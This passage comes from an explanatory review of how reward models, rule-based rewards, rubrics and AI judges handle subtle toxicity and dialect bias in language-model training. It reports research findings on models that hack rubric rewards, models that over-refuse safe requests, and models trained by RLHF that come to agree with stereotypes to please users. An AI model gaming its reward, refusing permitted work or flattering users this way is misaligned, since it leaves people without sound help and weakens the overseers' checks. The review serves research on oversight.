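The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of naming the stereotype, because explanations written with different background information can also differ in length, detail and accuracy. More information also did not always help. On offensive posts, people chose the explanation with the label over the one without it only 48% of the time.

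Vecchi and colleagues' remedy, also called HARM, builds on ArmoRM, which scores qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness separately and then combines the scores. HARM learns two new ways to weight those scores, one for offensive content and one for other content, and mixes the results. It ranked the stereotype-informed explanation above the label-only one in 79% of cases.

That is a large change from ArmoRM's 28%, but HARM was trained on pairs in which the stereotype-informed explanation was assumed to be better for offensive posts. People agreed with that ranking only 59% of the time. HARM may have learned to reward any mention of a stereotype, which would be a new shortcut in the opposite direction. Vecchi and colleagues acknowledge that the human preferences are noisy and that HARM should not decide what counts as offensive.

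### Two studies of dialect

Changing a text's dialect also changes its wording while mostly keeping its meaning. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English that many Black people speak in the United States and Canada. They used grammar and spelling rules to translate 1,843 RewardBench pairs from mainstream English. Accuracy fell by an average of four percentage points, a statistically significant drop for 12 of the models.

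Small changes in wording sometimes reversed a safety judgement. In one conversation, a user asked for a partner's phone PIN. One model favored a refusal when the conversation was in mainstream English, but favored the reply that disclosed the PIN after a translation that dropped "is" from the question.

Mire and colleagues also compared the two versions of each reply directly, and all 17 models gave mainstream English a higher average score. But on 2,365 pairs of human-written texts, mostly tweets, six models scored mainstream English significantly higher, nine scored African American Language significantly higher, and two showed no significant difference.

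Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, tested ten reward models by changing whether the question was in mainstream English or African American Language while keeping the answer the same. Eight models had a significant average preference for one dialect, but the direction depended on the task. Averaged over the models, scores were higher with mainstream English for algorithm problems and with African American Language for logic and planning. The difference for mathematics was not significant.

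| | Mire and colleagues | Elle |
|---|---|---|
| What changes in the matched texts | The reply | The question |
| Material | Chat replies translated by rule, and human-written texts | Reasoning problems |
| Size of the preference, in standard deviations | 0.44 to 1.03 on translated replies | At most 0.25 by task |
| Direction | Towards mainstream English on translated replies, mixed on human-written texts | Changes with the task |

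These results are less contradictory than they seem, because the two studies changed different parts of the conversation. A reward model learns only from score gaps between replies to the same question, so anything the question's dialect adds equally to every reply cancels out. Training doesn't fix the size of that shared effect, which could easily vary by model and topic, but it wouldn't change which reply ranks higher. A penalty on the reply's dialect does change the ranking, so the preference that Mire and colleagues found in translated replies is more serious for training.

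Unnatural text may explain part of that preference. In an earlier evaluation of the spelling rules, students who spoke African American Language rated the output 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. The reward models might be penalising odd spelling as well as dialect, which would fit the mixed results on human-written texts. But those texts had no user prompt, and tweets are unlike chat replies, so those results aren't conclusive either.

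Elle also scored single words and word fragments as answers to a question asking what "the greatest thing ever" is. Words and fragments found only in the dialect texts, such as "lil", scored higher on average than those found only in the mainstream texts, such as "Calculate". The two groups also differ in meaning, so this is weak evidence of a preference for the dialect. But it does suggest that the penalties in longer texts don't come simply from lower scores for dialect words.

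A better test would compare mainstream replies with replies that speakers of African American Language wrote to the same questions. It should also include mainstream replies with a similar amount of unusual spelling, to separate dialect from noise. Even then, a lower score for dialect might sometimes match what users want from a chatbot. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language found a chatbot less trustworthy if it used the dialect than if it used mainstream English.

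### What RewardBench 2 measures under safety

These problems may not show up in a standard safety score. The original RewardBench draws some of its safety questions from collections such as Do-Not-Answer, where the better reply is a refusal and the worse one is harmful, according to Vecchi and colleagues. Its successor, RewardBench 2, uses a taxonomy of requests that a chat model should not simply carry out, and checks whether the reward model favors replies that handle them properly. It excludes categories where the right response is debatable.

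Excluding debatable cases makes the answer key more reliable, but it also removes much subtle toxicity, since raters often disagree about whether a remark is demeaning. A test of when to refuse also can't distinguish replies A and B, because the question about hiring should be answered and both replies answer it.

When Movva and colleagues reversed labels in LMArena data, their reward model's safety accuracy on RewardBench 2 was much higher. The experiment showed that refusals strongly affect this score, so the increase gives no reason to think the model became any better at noticing slights.

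### What a direct test would need

Researchers could test implicit toxicity directly by starting with the earlier clean version of reply A, which is the same reply without the slight. They would then make several small edits to it and see which ones lower the score.

| Edit to the clean reply | Model that detects the implication | Model that reacts to the phrase | Model that reacts to rudeness |
|---|---|---|---|
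| Restore the slight about "people that age" | Falls | Falls | Same |
| Imply that the applicant will learn slowly, without that phrase | Falls | Same | Same |
| Warn that employers often underestimate "people that age" | Same | Falls | Same |
| Add an openly rude remark about the applicant | Falls | Same | Falls |

The full set of edits separates all three models, though no single edit does. The edits should be similar in length and fluency, and the test should repeat them in several ordinary chat prompts. Scoring identical texts more than once would show how much of a small score gap is numerical noise.

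The test also has to measure how much a slight lowers the score compared with how much good advice raises it. If the slight lowers the score by 0.5 points and the interview questions raise it by 1.2, as in the earlier example, a reward model would pass every comparison between the clean reply and the demeaning one but still score reply A above reply B. Adding and removing useful advice in the same replies would reveal this problem. Comparing the two effects within one model also avoids comparing scores across models that use different scales.

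Researchers should collect human labels as carefully as they make the edits. They should have many people vote independently on each version, including members of the group it describes, and compare the reward model's predictions with the actual split of opinion. They should also report results separately for each group, because a combined score could hide a weak result on age behind a strong one on religion.

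Measuring results precisely for each group requires many examples. With 161 pairs, the number in Gretel's discrimination category, a result near 50% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Reducing it to three points would take nearly 1,100 pairs per group.

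## Rewards built from written rules, AI judges and several scores

A developer who doesn't trust a reward model to infer the right rule from raters' choices can write the rule down. The rule might prohibit attributing a weakness to someone because of their age, and a language model could check every reply against it during training. Reply A would then lose points for the slight even if most raters had preferred it. This works only if someone thinks of the rule and the checking model detects the implication in "people that age".

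### Rule-based rewards

OpenAI's researchers used written rules to teach a chat model when to refuse and when to answer. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) started with a policy that sorts requests into those the model should refuse outright, those it should decline with sympathy and those it should answer. They broke the policy into 21 true-or-false statements about a reply, such as "Contains a short apology" or "Criticises the user's values". A second language model, the grader, reads the prompt and the reply and answers yes or no to each statement. The probability it gives to "yes" becomes the score for that statement, between 0 and 1.

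The total reward is a sum:

R = H + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

H is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, each φ is the grader's probability for one statement, and each w is that statement's weight. Mu and colleagues also combined the probabilities into five grades, from ideal to disallowed, and gave each grade a weight.

To fit the weights, they had a model write four replies to each prompt. For a request that calls for a refusal, these might be one ideal refusal, two flawed ones and one reply containing the forbidden material. The policy determines which reply in each pair is better, and fitting minimises this loss:

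max(0, 1 + R(worse reply) − R(better reply))

The loss is zero when the better reply scores at least one point higher than the worse one. Fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop because there are so few weights.

People labelled only 518 replies, which the researchers used to refine the grader's instructions. On these replies, the smallest grader averaged 44% accuracy and the largest averaged 94%. Accuracy on new replies may be lower because the researchers refined the instructions using this same set.

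### How one weight reverses the ranking

Suppose a developer adds the statement "the reply attributes a weakness to a person because of their age". As before, the helpfulness model gives reply A 1.8 and reply B 1.0. The slight doesn't affect its score, so the clean version of reply A also gets 1.8. In the last row of the table, a harmless warning that employers often underestimate "people that age" replaces the slight, and the grader's verdict is uncertain.

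| Reply | Helpfulness score | Grader's probability | Total, weight −0.5 | Total, weight −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, with the slight | 1.8 | 0.90 | 1.35 | 0.00 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| A, without the slight | 1.8 | 0.05 | 1.78 | 1.70 |
| A, with the harmless warning | 1.8 | 0.60 | 1.50 | 0.60 |

At a weight of −0.5, reply A still scores higher than reply B. The ranking reverses when the weight falls below −0.94, which is the 0.8-point lead divided by the 0.85 difference in the grader's probabilities. Fitting the weight to this pair alone would move it to about −2.1, where B leads by one point. The clean version of reply A scores highest at every negative weight, so training pushes the chat model to keep the interview questions and drop the slight.

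A heavier weight also increases the effect of the grader's mistakes. At a weight of −2, the harmless warning scores below reply B, and a chat model might learn to avoid mentioning age discrimination. If the grader mostly missed the slight and gave reply A a probability of 0.2, the weight would have to be more negative than −5.3 to reverse the ranking. If the grader gave both replies the same probability, no weight would reverse it.

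### Comparison with human feedback

Mu and colleagues compared three chat models. The first learned only from helpfulness data, and the second also learned from people's ratings of replies to safety prompts. The third learned from the helpfulness score plus the rule-based reward. Researchers judged answers to 353 prompts without knowing which model had written each one.

| Training | Replies with disallowed content | Safe requests refused |
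|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 6.4% | 1.9% |
| Helpfulness and human safety ratings | 0.0% | 15.3% |
| Helpfulness and rule-based reward | 2.7% | 3.0% |

Training on the rules avoided most of the over-refusal but allowed some unsafe replies that training on human ratings prevented. On a harder public set of unsafe prompts, the researchers' automated check found disallowed content in 4.0% of replies from the rule-trained model and 0.2% of replies from the model trained on human ratings.

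Some of the over-refusal may come from how the human data was collected. The first model trained on it refused every safe request in the evaluation, because too few of the examples with safe requests included a low-ranked refusal. The researchers added more such examples before the comparison in the table, but the data may still have been unbalanced. One advantage of rules is that a developer can correct them and see the effect at once, while collecting new human data can take much longer.

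The tests all concerned explicit harm: erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. Two of the 21 statements cover insulting and threatening language, but the researchers applied them only to replies that should refuse. The model should answer the employer's question about hiring, and for such questions the only statements that might catch a slight are a general one about disallowed content and one about criticising the user. A developer could easily add the statement about age, but the 94% average accuracy comes from more obvious features and doesn't show how well a grader would judge that statement. Mu and colleagues say their method suits behaviour that separates into explicit, easily judged statements.

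### Broad principles and detailed constitutions

AI feedback began with much broader instructions. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model revises its own answers according to written principles and then judges which of two answers follows them better. Its judgements replace people's judgements about harm in the preference data used to train a reward model.

Mu and colleagues object that a principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the model to decide what counts as harm. A second problem is that Constitutional AI turns the judge's decisions into preference pairs. Even if the judge detects subtle slights, the reward model trained on those pairs can still learn to detect only rudeness. Checking each rule directly during training avoids this step.

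Anthropic has since published a detailed constitution for its Claude models. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn it into 329 separately scored items, covering behavior such as overstating certainty or giving needlessly harsh feedback. The reward is a weighted sum of the scores, with starting weights fitted to an AI's rankings of replies. The experiments used 89 of the items. For each prompt, the researchers chose the highest-scoring reply from a fixed set and trained a chat model to imitate it. This gives the model less opportunity to exploit errors in the reward than reinforcement learning does.

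Unlike ordinary rules, the discrimination items need more than one reply to check, because a single reply may not be enough to reveal discrimination when an unfavorable judgement can reflect someone's real qualifications. The grader therefore compares the reply with new replies to the same prompt with the demographic information removed. For reply A, the developer would remove the applicant's age and check whether the advice about patience disappears.

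One comparison could easily mislead, so better evidence requires generating more text. If the chat model recommends patience in half of its replies whatever the applicant's age, one fresh reply would lack the advice half the time and wrongly suggest age bias. Three fresh replies would all lack it only one time in eight.

Gaebler and colleagues also trained rewards on preference labels that contained gender bias. Standard reward models largely reproduced the bias, while the weighted items passed on substantially less of it to the chat models. A sum of named behaviors can represent only the preferences that its items capture, which limits what it can learn from biased labels. This result is more relevant to implicit harm than tests with dangerous requests are, but the experiment covered gender bias in labels and didn't test whether the grader would detect a demeaning remark about age.

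### A rubric for each prompt

Other researchers write a separate checklist, or rubric, for each prompt. In the version that Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, an AI judge decides whether each item holds, and the reward is

(weight of desired items present + weight of undesired items absent) / total weight

Suppose the rubric for the hiring question gives 4 points for comparing the applicant's record with the job description, 4 for good interview questions and 2 for avoiding a slight about age. Reply A contains the slight but meets the other two criteria, so it gets 8 out of 10, or 0.8. Reply B lacks only the good interview questions and gets 0.6. If avoiding the slight were worth 5 points, A would get 8 out of 13 (0.62) and B would get 9 out of 13 (0.69). If the rubric omitted the slight, reply A and the same reply without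 the slight would both get a perfect score.

Omissions like this are likely because it's much easier to list what a good answer should contain than every way it could go wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 rubric items from 500 prompts. Items that reward including something carried 90.2% of the weight, and items that penalise errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the shares were 76.1% and 22.5%.

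A better judge does not make up for an incomplete rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a chat model on medical questions using a fairly accurate judge, then had three leading AI models compare its answers with the original model's. When given the rubric, the three preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but without it they preferred the original on 78.4%. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, relevant and concise. These experiments covered medicine and science, not toxicity, but a rubric would miss an unlisted slight in the same way.

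Rubric scores record the reasons that an overall preference leaves out. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that they also contain the preference, since comparing two replies' scores shows which reply is preferred.

A rubric reward can also place a limit on how much good advice makes up for harm. Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2025), in *QA-LIGN*, had language models expand the principles of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness into 167 questions, grouped into 40 dimensions. A failed yes-or-no check gives its whole dimension a score of −1. The scores are averaged within each principle, and the basic reward is

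min(harmlessness, average of all three principles)

Under this rule, the total can never exceed the harmlessness score. But a mild slight may lower the total only a little, because the harmlessness score is an average. Suppose harmlessness has ten dimensions, and reply A scores −1 on one and 1 on the other nine. Its harmlessness is 0.8, so with perfect scores for helpfulness and honesty its reward is also 0.8. If reply B is perfectly harmless and honest but scores 0.1 for helpfulness, its reward is only 0.7. A developer who wanted any slight to be decisive would have to cap the total at the score of the worst harmlessness dimension.

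Dineen and colleagues report that their training reduced the success of attempts to elicit harmful answers by up to 68.7%, and produced fewer false refusals than direct preference optimisation. They trained on openly harmful requests and used a guard model to count unsafe replies, so the results don't show whether the questions catch slights. One of their sample questions asks whether the reply contains hate speech or slurs, and reply A would probably pass that question. *RUBAS* (2026) uses yes-or-no rubrics to train agents for safety, but its criteria cover tool use as well as the final response.

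Adding a rule about harm can also encourage refusals. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes how a model that refuses every request can satisfy a safety item while failing the helpfulness item. For example, a chat model that declined to discuss older job applicants would avoid slighting them, but it would also give an employer no advice on treating them fairly.

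### Judges that reason before scoring

An ordinary reward model outputs only a number. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) distinguishes it from a generative reward model, which also writes a critique. In *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025), the judge receives a question and two replies and analyses them for harmlessness, accuracy and other qualities before giving a verdict. *Think Twice* (2025) adds a second reading, in which the judge rechecks a few points it has flagged as possibly faulty.

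The main argument for using reasoning judges against implicit toxicity is that once a judge has stated a reply's implication, it can penalise it as it would an open insult. For example, a judge might write that the user mentioned only the applicant's age, that reply A predicts trouble with software, and that the prediction therefore relies on a stereotype.

Research on abuse detection gives the argument some support. Another survey, *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), reports that models do significantly better on nuanced datasets when they write out their reasoning before the label. It also reports that training on HateCOT, a collection of more than 52,000 abuse examples with explanations, helps models handle kinds of abuse they haven't seen. *SoftHateBench* (2026), a test of subtle hostility that stays within platform rules, also concludes that moderation systems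 need to reason about what they read.

Most of the evidence for reasoning reward models concerns general quality. *Think Twice* reports better detection of subtle factual and logical errors. *ReasonGRM* (2025) uses benchmarks with a broad safety category, where a judge can often score well by preferring refusals. Neither result shows that a judge would notice a subtle insult in a helpful answer.

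Reasoning can also lead a judge to the wrong conclusion. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026), a study of implicit hate speech, describes language models that read too much into harmless comments. In another example, pleasant words led the model to imagine an innocent scene and miss the malice in a comment about the persecution of a minority. Reply A's friendly tone could mislead a judge in the same way, though these are selected cases and don't show how often this happens.

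False alarms on polite text are common enough to matter. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) tested GPT-4o on online comments that people had labelled benign. The model was less likely to flag comments without offensive terms, but these still made up roughly half of its false alarms. A judge that looks for hidden meanings could raise even more, since almost any mention of a group can be read as hostile.

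Reasoning also reduces some models' own biases much more than others'. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning lowered the average implicit bias score by 0.408 for Claude, 0.283 for GPT (from 0.413 to 0.130) and only 0.001 for Llama. The experiment measured bias in the models' own responses, not how well they judged other responses, so a developer would need to test each judge separately.

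Reading the judge's explanation is only a partial check. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared bias in the written reasoning of five models with bias in their answers. For most of the 11 kinds of bias, the correlation was below 0.6, so one accounts for less than 36% of the variation in the other. A judge could write a fair analysis of reply A and still give it a biased score.

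The judge also needs the right information. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested instruction following and arithmetic, and found that a judge given the user's request but not the constraints on the answer did nearly as much damage as one given neither. To assess reply A, a judge needs the rule about age and the whole conversation, which shows whether the applicant had asked for software training.

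### Ensembles of reward models

Another approach scores each reply with several reward models, called an ensemble, and lowers the reward when they disagree. One common rule subtracts the standard deviation of the scores from their average. In the earlier example, where five scorers disagreed about reply A, this lowers A's reward from 1.8 to 0.95, so reply B wins narrowly if all five give it 1.0. If all five miss the slight in reply A, their scores for it barely differ, so the rule deducts almost nothing and A wins easily.

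The scores first need a common scale. Only the gaps between a reward model's scores are meaningful, so two models can appear to disagree even when they rank replies identically. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) dealt with this by adding a small penalty during training that keeps the two scores in each pair centred near zero.

They then tested ensembles of five reward models on summaries and helpful dialogue. In one test, a single reward model or an ensemble picked the best of many summaries of a Reddit post, and a larger reward model compared that choice with an ordinary summary. The choice won 85.3% of the time with a typical single model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared the same initial training on general text, and 90% with an ensemble whose members went through that training separately. Subtracting the standard deviation from the average score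 made little difference.

The reward models in the more diverse ensemble still shared some errors. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half of the chat model's answers were lists, compared with only about 8% of the answers in the preference data. Every reward model in the ensemble gave lists higher scores, so disagreement among them did not reveal the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues did not test toxicity.

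Shared errors survive averaging for a simple reason. Suppose scorer i gives a reply

sᵢ = q + c + eᵢ

where q is the reply's true quality, c is an error that all the scorers share and eᵢ is scorer i's own error. Averaging many scorers tends to cancel the eᵢ terms but leaves c untouched. The difference between two scores is eᵢ − eⱼ, which doesn't contain c at all. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) develops this point formally and concludes that disagreement cannot reveal an error common to all the judges.

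c could be large for subtle toxicity. Most of the dedicated reward models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested favored gender stereotypes, so combining them would probably produce a steadier score with much the same bias.

Running five reward models also takes about five times as much compute as running one. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews designs that need less, including one network with several scoring layers and a single model made by averaging the parameters of several others. However, results from Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models sharing most of a network are more likely to make the same errors.

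### AI judges with the same blind spots

AI judges often share errors with the models they score. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same provider or family, because a judge accepts wrong answers that it would also have given. By the same logic, a judge that would write "people that age" may fail to flag the phrase.

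Some of the methods above are prone to this problem. Dineen and colleagues used the same model as the judge and as the starting point for training. They chose a model without safety training because safety-trained models often refuse to assess harmful material. Gaebler and colleagues also had the model they were training score its own candidate replies.

A stronger judge, or a different kind of judge, may still make many of the same mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a cheaper kind of judge, even at high effort. Both findings come from general questions and grading tasks, so the amount of overlap may be different for slights.

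Even partial overlap greatly reduces the value of a second judge. Suppose each of two judges misses 30% of slights. If their errors are independent, both miss the same slight 9% of the time. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the figure is

0.3² + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.195

so they jointly miss about 20% of slights. If the errors coincide completely, the second judge catches nothing new.

A high correlation with human scores doesn't rule out these problems. In *EuroExec* (2026), an AI judge's scores for executive decision tasks correlated strongly with people's scores, but the judge overrated the best systems and underrated the worst. This exaggerated spread helped produce the strong correlation, while the judge missed much of the subtlety in the human scores.

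### Cost, and what people still have to decide

Detailed rules multiply the number of judgements. An ordinary reward model produces 40,000 scores for four replies to each of 10,000 prompts. Checking each of those replies against 89 items takes 3.56 million judgements. An AI judge can assess many items in one call, as it did for Mahmoud and colleagues, but it still processes and generates far more text than a model that outputs one number.

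Cheaper judges make more mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several judges with the majority verdict of three leading models on 1,000 medical prompts. GPT-4o-mini wrongly marked a rubric item as present in 10.3% of all its judgements, compared with 4.8% for the more expensive GPT-OSS-120B. If GPT-OSS-120B had the same error rate on a rule about slights, it would wrongly flag about 480 replies in a set of 10,000 where only 50 contained a slight. The real rate could be higher or lower, so to measure it the developer needs people to label examples of both slights and harmless remarks about age.

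People also have to write the rule and decide where it applies, for example at what point advice to set aside time for software training becomes demeaning. The weight is a separate decision. Fitting can find a weight that reproduces a chosen ranking, but someone first has to decide that reply B should rank above reply A even though B's advice is weaker.

Raters should then read a random sample of the replies that every judge passed. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a stronger judge from another model family to find items that the training judge wrongly credits. This comparison can direct raters to many of the training judge's mistakes, but not to slights that both judges miss or that no rule covers.

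The sample has to be fairly large. If 0.5% of the passed replies contain a slight, a rater who notices every slight would need to read about 600 of them for a 95% chance of finding at least one. A rater who notices only 40% of slights, as in the earlier example, would need to read about 1,500.

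## What optimisation and live user feedback do to a reward model's mistakes

When a reward model scores demeaning replies slightly too high, the error may barely show in a single comparison. But the chat model trains on those scores over and over, so the preference can come to dominate what it writes. User feedback after release doesn't always correct the mistake, because users sometimes reward the same replies.

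### How a small error grows

As before, ideal training makes each reply's new probability proportional to its old one multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is the reply's score and β sets the drift penalty. Suppose 2% of the starting model's answers to the hiring question contain a slight, and the reward model scores these answers 0.3 points higher because they sound warmer. If all else is equal, their new share is

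0.02 × e^(0.3/β) / (0.02 × e^(0.3/β) + 0.98)

With β at 0.1, the multiplier is e³, or about 20, so the share rises to 0.40/1.38, or 29%. With β at 0.05, the multiplier is e⁶, or about 403, and the share rises to 89%.

| β | Slight scores 0.3 higher | Slight makes no difference | Slight scores 0.3 lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 2% | 1.5% |
| 0.2 | 8.4% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 29% | 2% | 0.1% |
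| 0.05 | 89% | 2% | 0.005% |

A gap of 0.3 points means the reward model predicts that 57 raters in 100 would choose the reply with the slight, close to an even split. The last column shows that training amplifies a small correct penalty just as strongly. If slights don't affect the reward model's score, training leaves them as common as they were.

These shares apply when training reaches the exact optimum, which real training may not do. They still hold if replies also differ in ways unrelated to slights. If slights appear mostly in the better-written replies, as in reply A, their share grows faster.

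Choosing among replies can have a similar effect without further training. If a developer samples 16 replies and keeps the one with the highest score, there is a 28% chance that at least one contains a slight, and the developer then keeps that reply. With 100 samples, the chance is 87%.

### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation means training so hard against a reward model that its score keeps rising while real quality falls. Measuring it with human raters would take a huge number of judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's labels for 100,000 pairs of replies. They then optimised chat models against these smaller models and checked the results with the gold one.

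The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept climbing. For reinforcement learning, this formula fitted the gold score well:

R(d) = d(a − b ln d)

Here d is the square root of the divergence from the starting model, whose gold score is set at zero, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. If a were 1 and b were 0.5, the gold score would peak at 1.36 when d is 2.7 and return to zero when d is 7.4. Larger reward models and more data gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. Slights may appear in far fewer comparisons than that, although the threshold was for general quality and could differ for one kind of harm.

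Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in real quality mostly to replies that differ from anything in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, then keep rewarding length after the extra text has stopped helping. Random scoring errors don't fully explain the fall. Gao and colleagues show that if the errors are normally distributed and independent of quality, real quality keeps rising with the score, only more slowly.

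Later research found the same pattern without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to models trained directly on preference pairs, measuring quality by GPT-4's judgements. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) calls the 2022 experiment the closest empirical precedent for its own work, but notes that the experiment did not produce an explicit law for the amount of preference data.

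These curves measure overall quality, so they could easily miss slights becoming more common. Gao and colleagues also treat the gold model's score as the truth by definition. They acknowledge that real labels can differ from what people intended, and that their experiment does not capture this. If the raters behind a gold model had overlooked the remark about "people that age", the gold score would not fall as the remark became more common. A developer could stop training at the peak of that score and still have a chat model that slights older applicants in 29% of its answers.

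### Automatic scores after detoxification

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021), an early study of toxicity, compared automatic scores with human judgements after strong optimisation. The study used three methods other than RLHF to reduce the toxicity of a language model with 1.4 billion parameters: filtering its training data, choosing the least toxic of up to four outputs, and using a classifier to steer the model as it generated text.

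Given a toxic opening, the original model had an 87% chance of producing at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts, according to Google's Perspective API. Combining the strictest data filter with output filtering reduced this to 8%. Human raters also found that average toxicity fell, so the improvement was real.

After strong detoxification, high toxicity scores became misleading, and human raters judged most of the continuations that scored above 0.75 to be harmless. Mentions of identity groups caused many of the false alarms. With the strictest data filter alone, 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

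As a language model's output becomes less toxic, a larger share of a classifier's flags can be wrong, even if its error rates stay the same. Suppose the classifier flags 80% of toxic texts and 2% of harmless ones. If 10% of all texts are toxic, 82% of its flags are correct. If detoxification reduces the toxic share to 0.5%, only 17% are correct. A developer who kept training to remove the remaining flags would mostly be removing harmless text.

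Detoxification had already caused this kind of harm. Filtering the training data made the model worse at predicting all kinds of text, especially text about women and some ethnic minorities, and tweets in African American English. Welbl and colleagues explicitly excluded harmful stereotypes from their study and oversampled texts with high toxicity scores for human review, so their results are much better evidence about false alarms than about subtle insults that go undetected.

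### Stereotypes that human feedback missed

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) looked for prejudice that a model does not state openly. The researchers gave language models texts in African American English and in standard American English, then measured which adjectives the models associated with the speaker. The prompts never mentioned race. In a separate test, they asked the models about African Americans directly.

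They compared GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained without human feedback, with its successor GPT-3.5, which had learned from human feedback. The table gives the average favorability of the adjectives on a scale from −2 to 2.

| Stereotypes | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Overt, with race stated | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Covert, from dialect alone | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The overt improvement is statistically significant, but the covert change is not. Hofmann and colleagues point out that common feedback datasets contain no examples that teach equal treatment of the two dialects. A reward model trained on them can learn to penalise an openly racist statement but gets little training signal to penalise a covert association. This fits the middle column of the first table, where training doesn't change a behavior that has no effect on the score. But the two models may have differed in more than human feedback,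 so the comparison can't establish the cause.

Both models are now old, but researchers have found similar covert bias in newer ones. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, tested GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-8B on 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same intent. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, and the tweets in African American English generally received worse ratings. The gap was larger when the models were given both versions together. This is worrying for AI judges because they often compare two replies, although choosing between replies is a different task from rating tweets.

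Stating the dialect increased the bias further, contrary to the earlier finding that models' prejudice is less visible when race is explicit. Human feedback may therefore have trained models to describe a racial group favourably without training them to treat its dialect fairly. Training Llama to give both versions of a tweet the same ratings reduced the bias on some traits, but the improvement was inconsistent in side-by-side comparisons.

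Other recent results point the same way:

- All 19 models in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) rated texts in African American English as less professional and their writers as less educated. Eighteen also rated the texts as more toxic.
- Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, found that ten open-weight models associated African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives in decisions about housing. A language model wrote the Pidgin sentences, though two native speakers of Nigerian English checked them.
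- *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) found bias in nearly every model it tested, including GPT-5 Mini. Larger models in the same family were more biased.

These studies show that covert bias persists in models whose developers have tried to make them harmless, but not whether RLHF left it unchanged or made it worse. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) did compare aligned models with unaligned ones, and reports that alignment increased implicit bias. When a word such as "black" could refer to either race or color, the aligned models were less likely to represent race in their early layers. The researchers suggest that the models' safeguards therefore fail to activate, and they reduced the bias by making the models more sensitive to race. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) cites research in which alignment suppressed open stereotyping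 but left the underlying associations in place.

### Toxicity and agreement with stereotypes after RLHF

In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) tested four models with up to 7 billion parameters at each stage of training. They first trained the models to imitate the preferred replies in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, then applied either reinforcement learning or direct preference optimisation.

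Toxicity rose slightly in the imitation stage and fell again in the second, so it barely changed overall. The training data help to explain this. The Perspective API scored 5.7% of the preferred replies above 0.5 for toxicity, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones. The models learned to copy some toxic replies during imitation, then learned from the comparisons to avoid the rejected replies, which were toxic more often.

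However, the models became much more likely to agree with stereotypes. When the researchers asked them whether they agreed with 1,152 stereotypical statements, the share of "yes" answers rose from under 40% to over 80%. Most of the increase came from the imitation stage, so over-optimisation against a reward model was not the main cause.

The models may have become more likely to say yes. Li and colleagues suggest that helpfulness data taught the models to agree with users. Another result fits this explanation, because when the researchers asked whether 983 immoral actions were against human morality, the share of wrong "no" answers fell from 56.8% to about 40%. A habit of answering "yes" would improve that score and worsen the one on stereotypes. A balanced test would also need statements that reject stereotypes and actions that are morally acceptable.

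Even if the cause is a general habit of agreeing, that habit could do harm in conversation. An employer who asks whether older people struggle with software may get a friendly yes. A toxicity classifier would probably pass that answer, as it passed most of these models' output.

### Users as a source of reward

Developers can also use feedback from a deployed product as a reward. Users click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, choose between two replies, or react in their next message. This feedback is plentiful and covers real requests, but it measures whether a reply pleased the user, which may have little to do with whether the reply harmed anyone.

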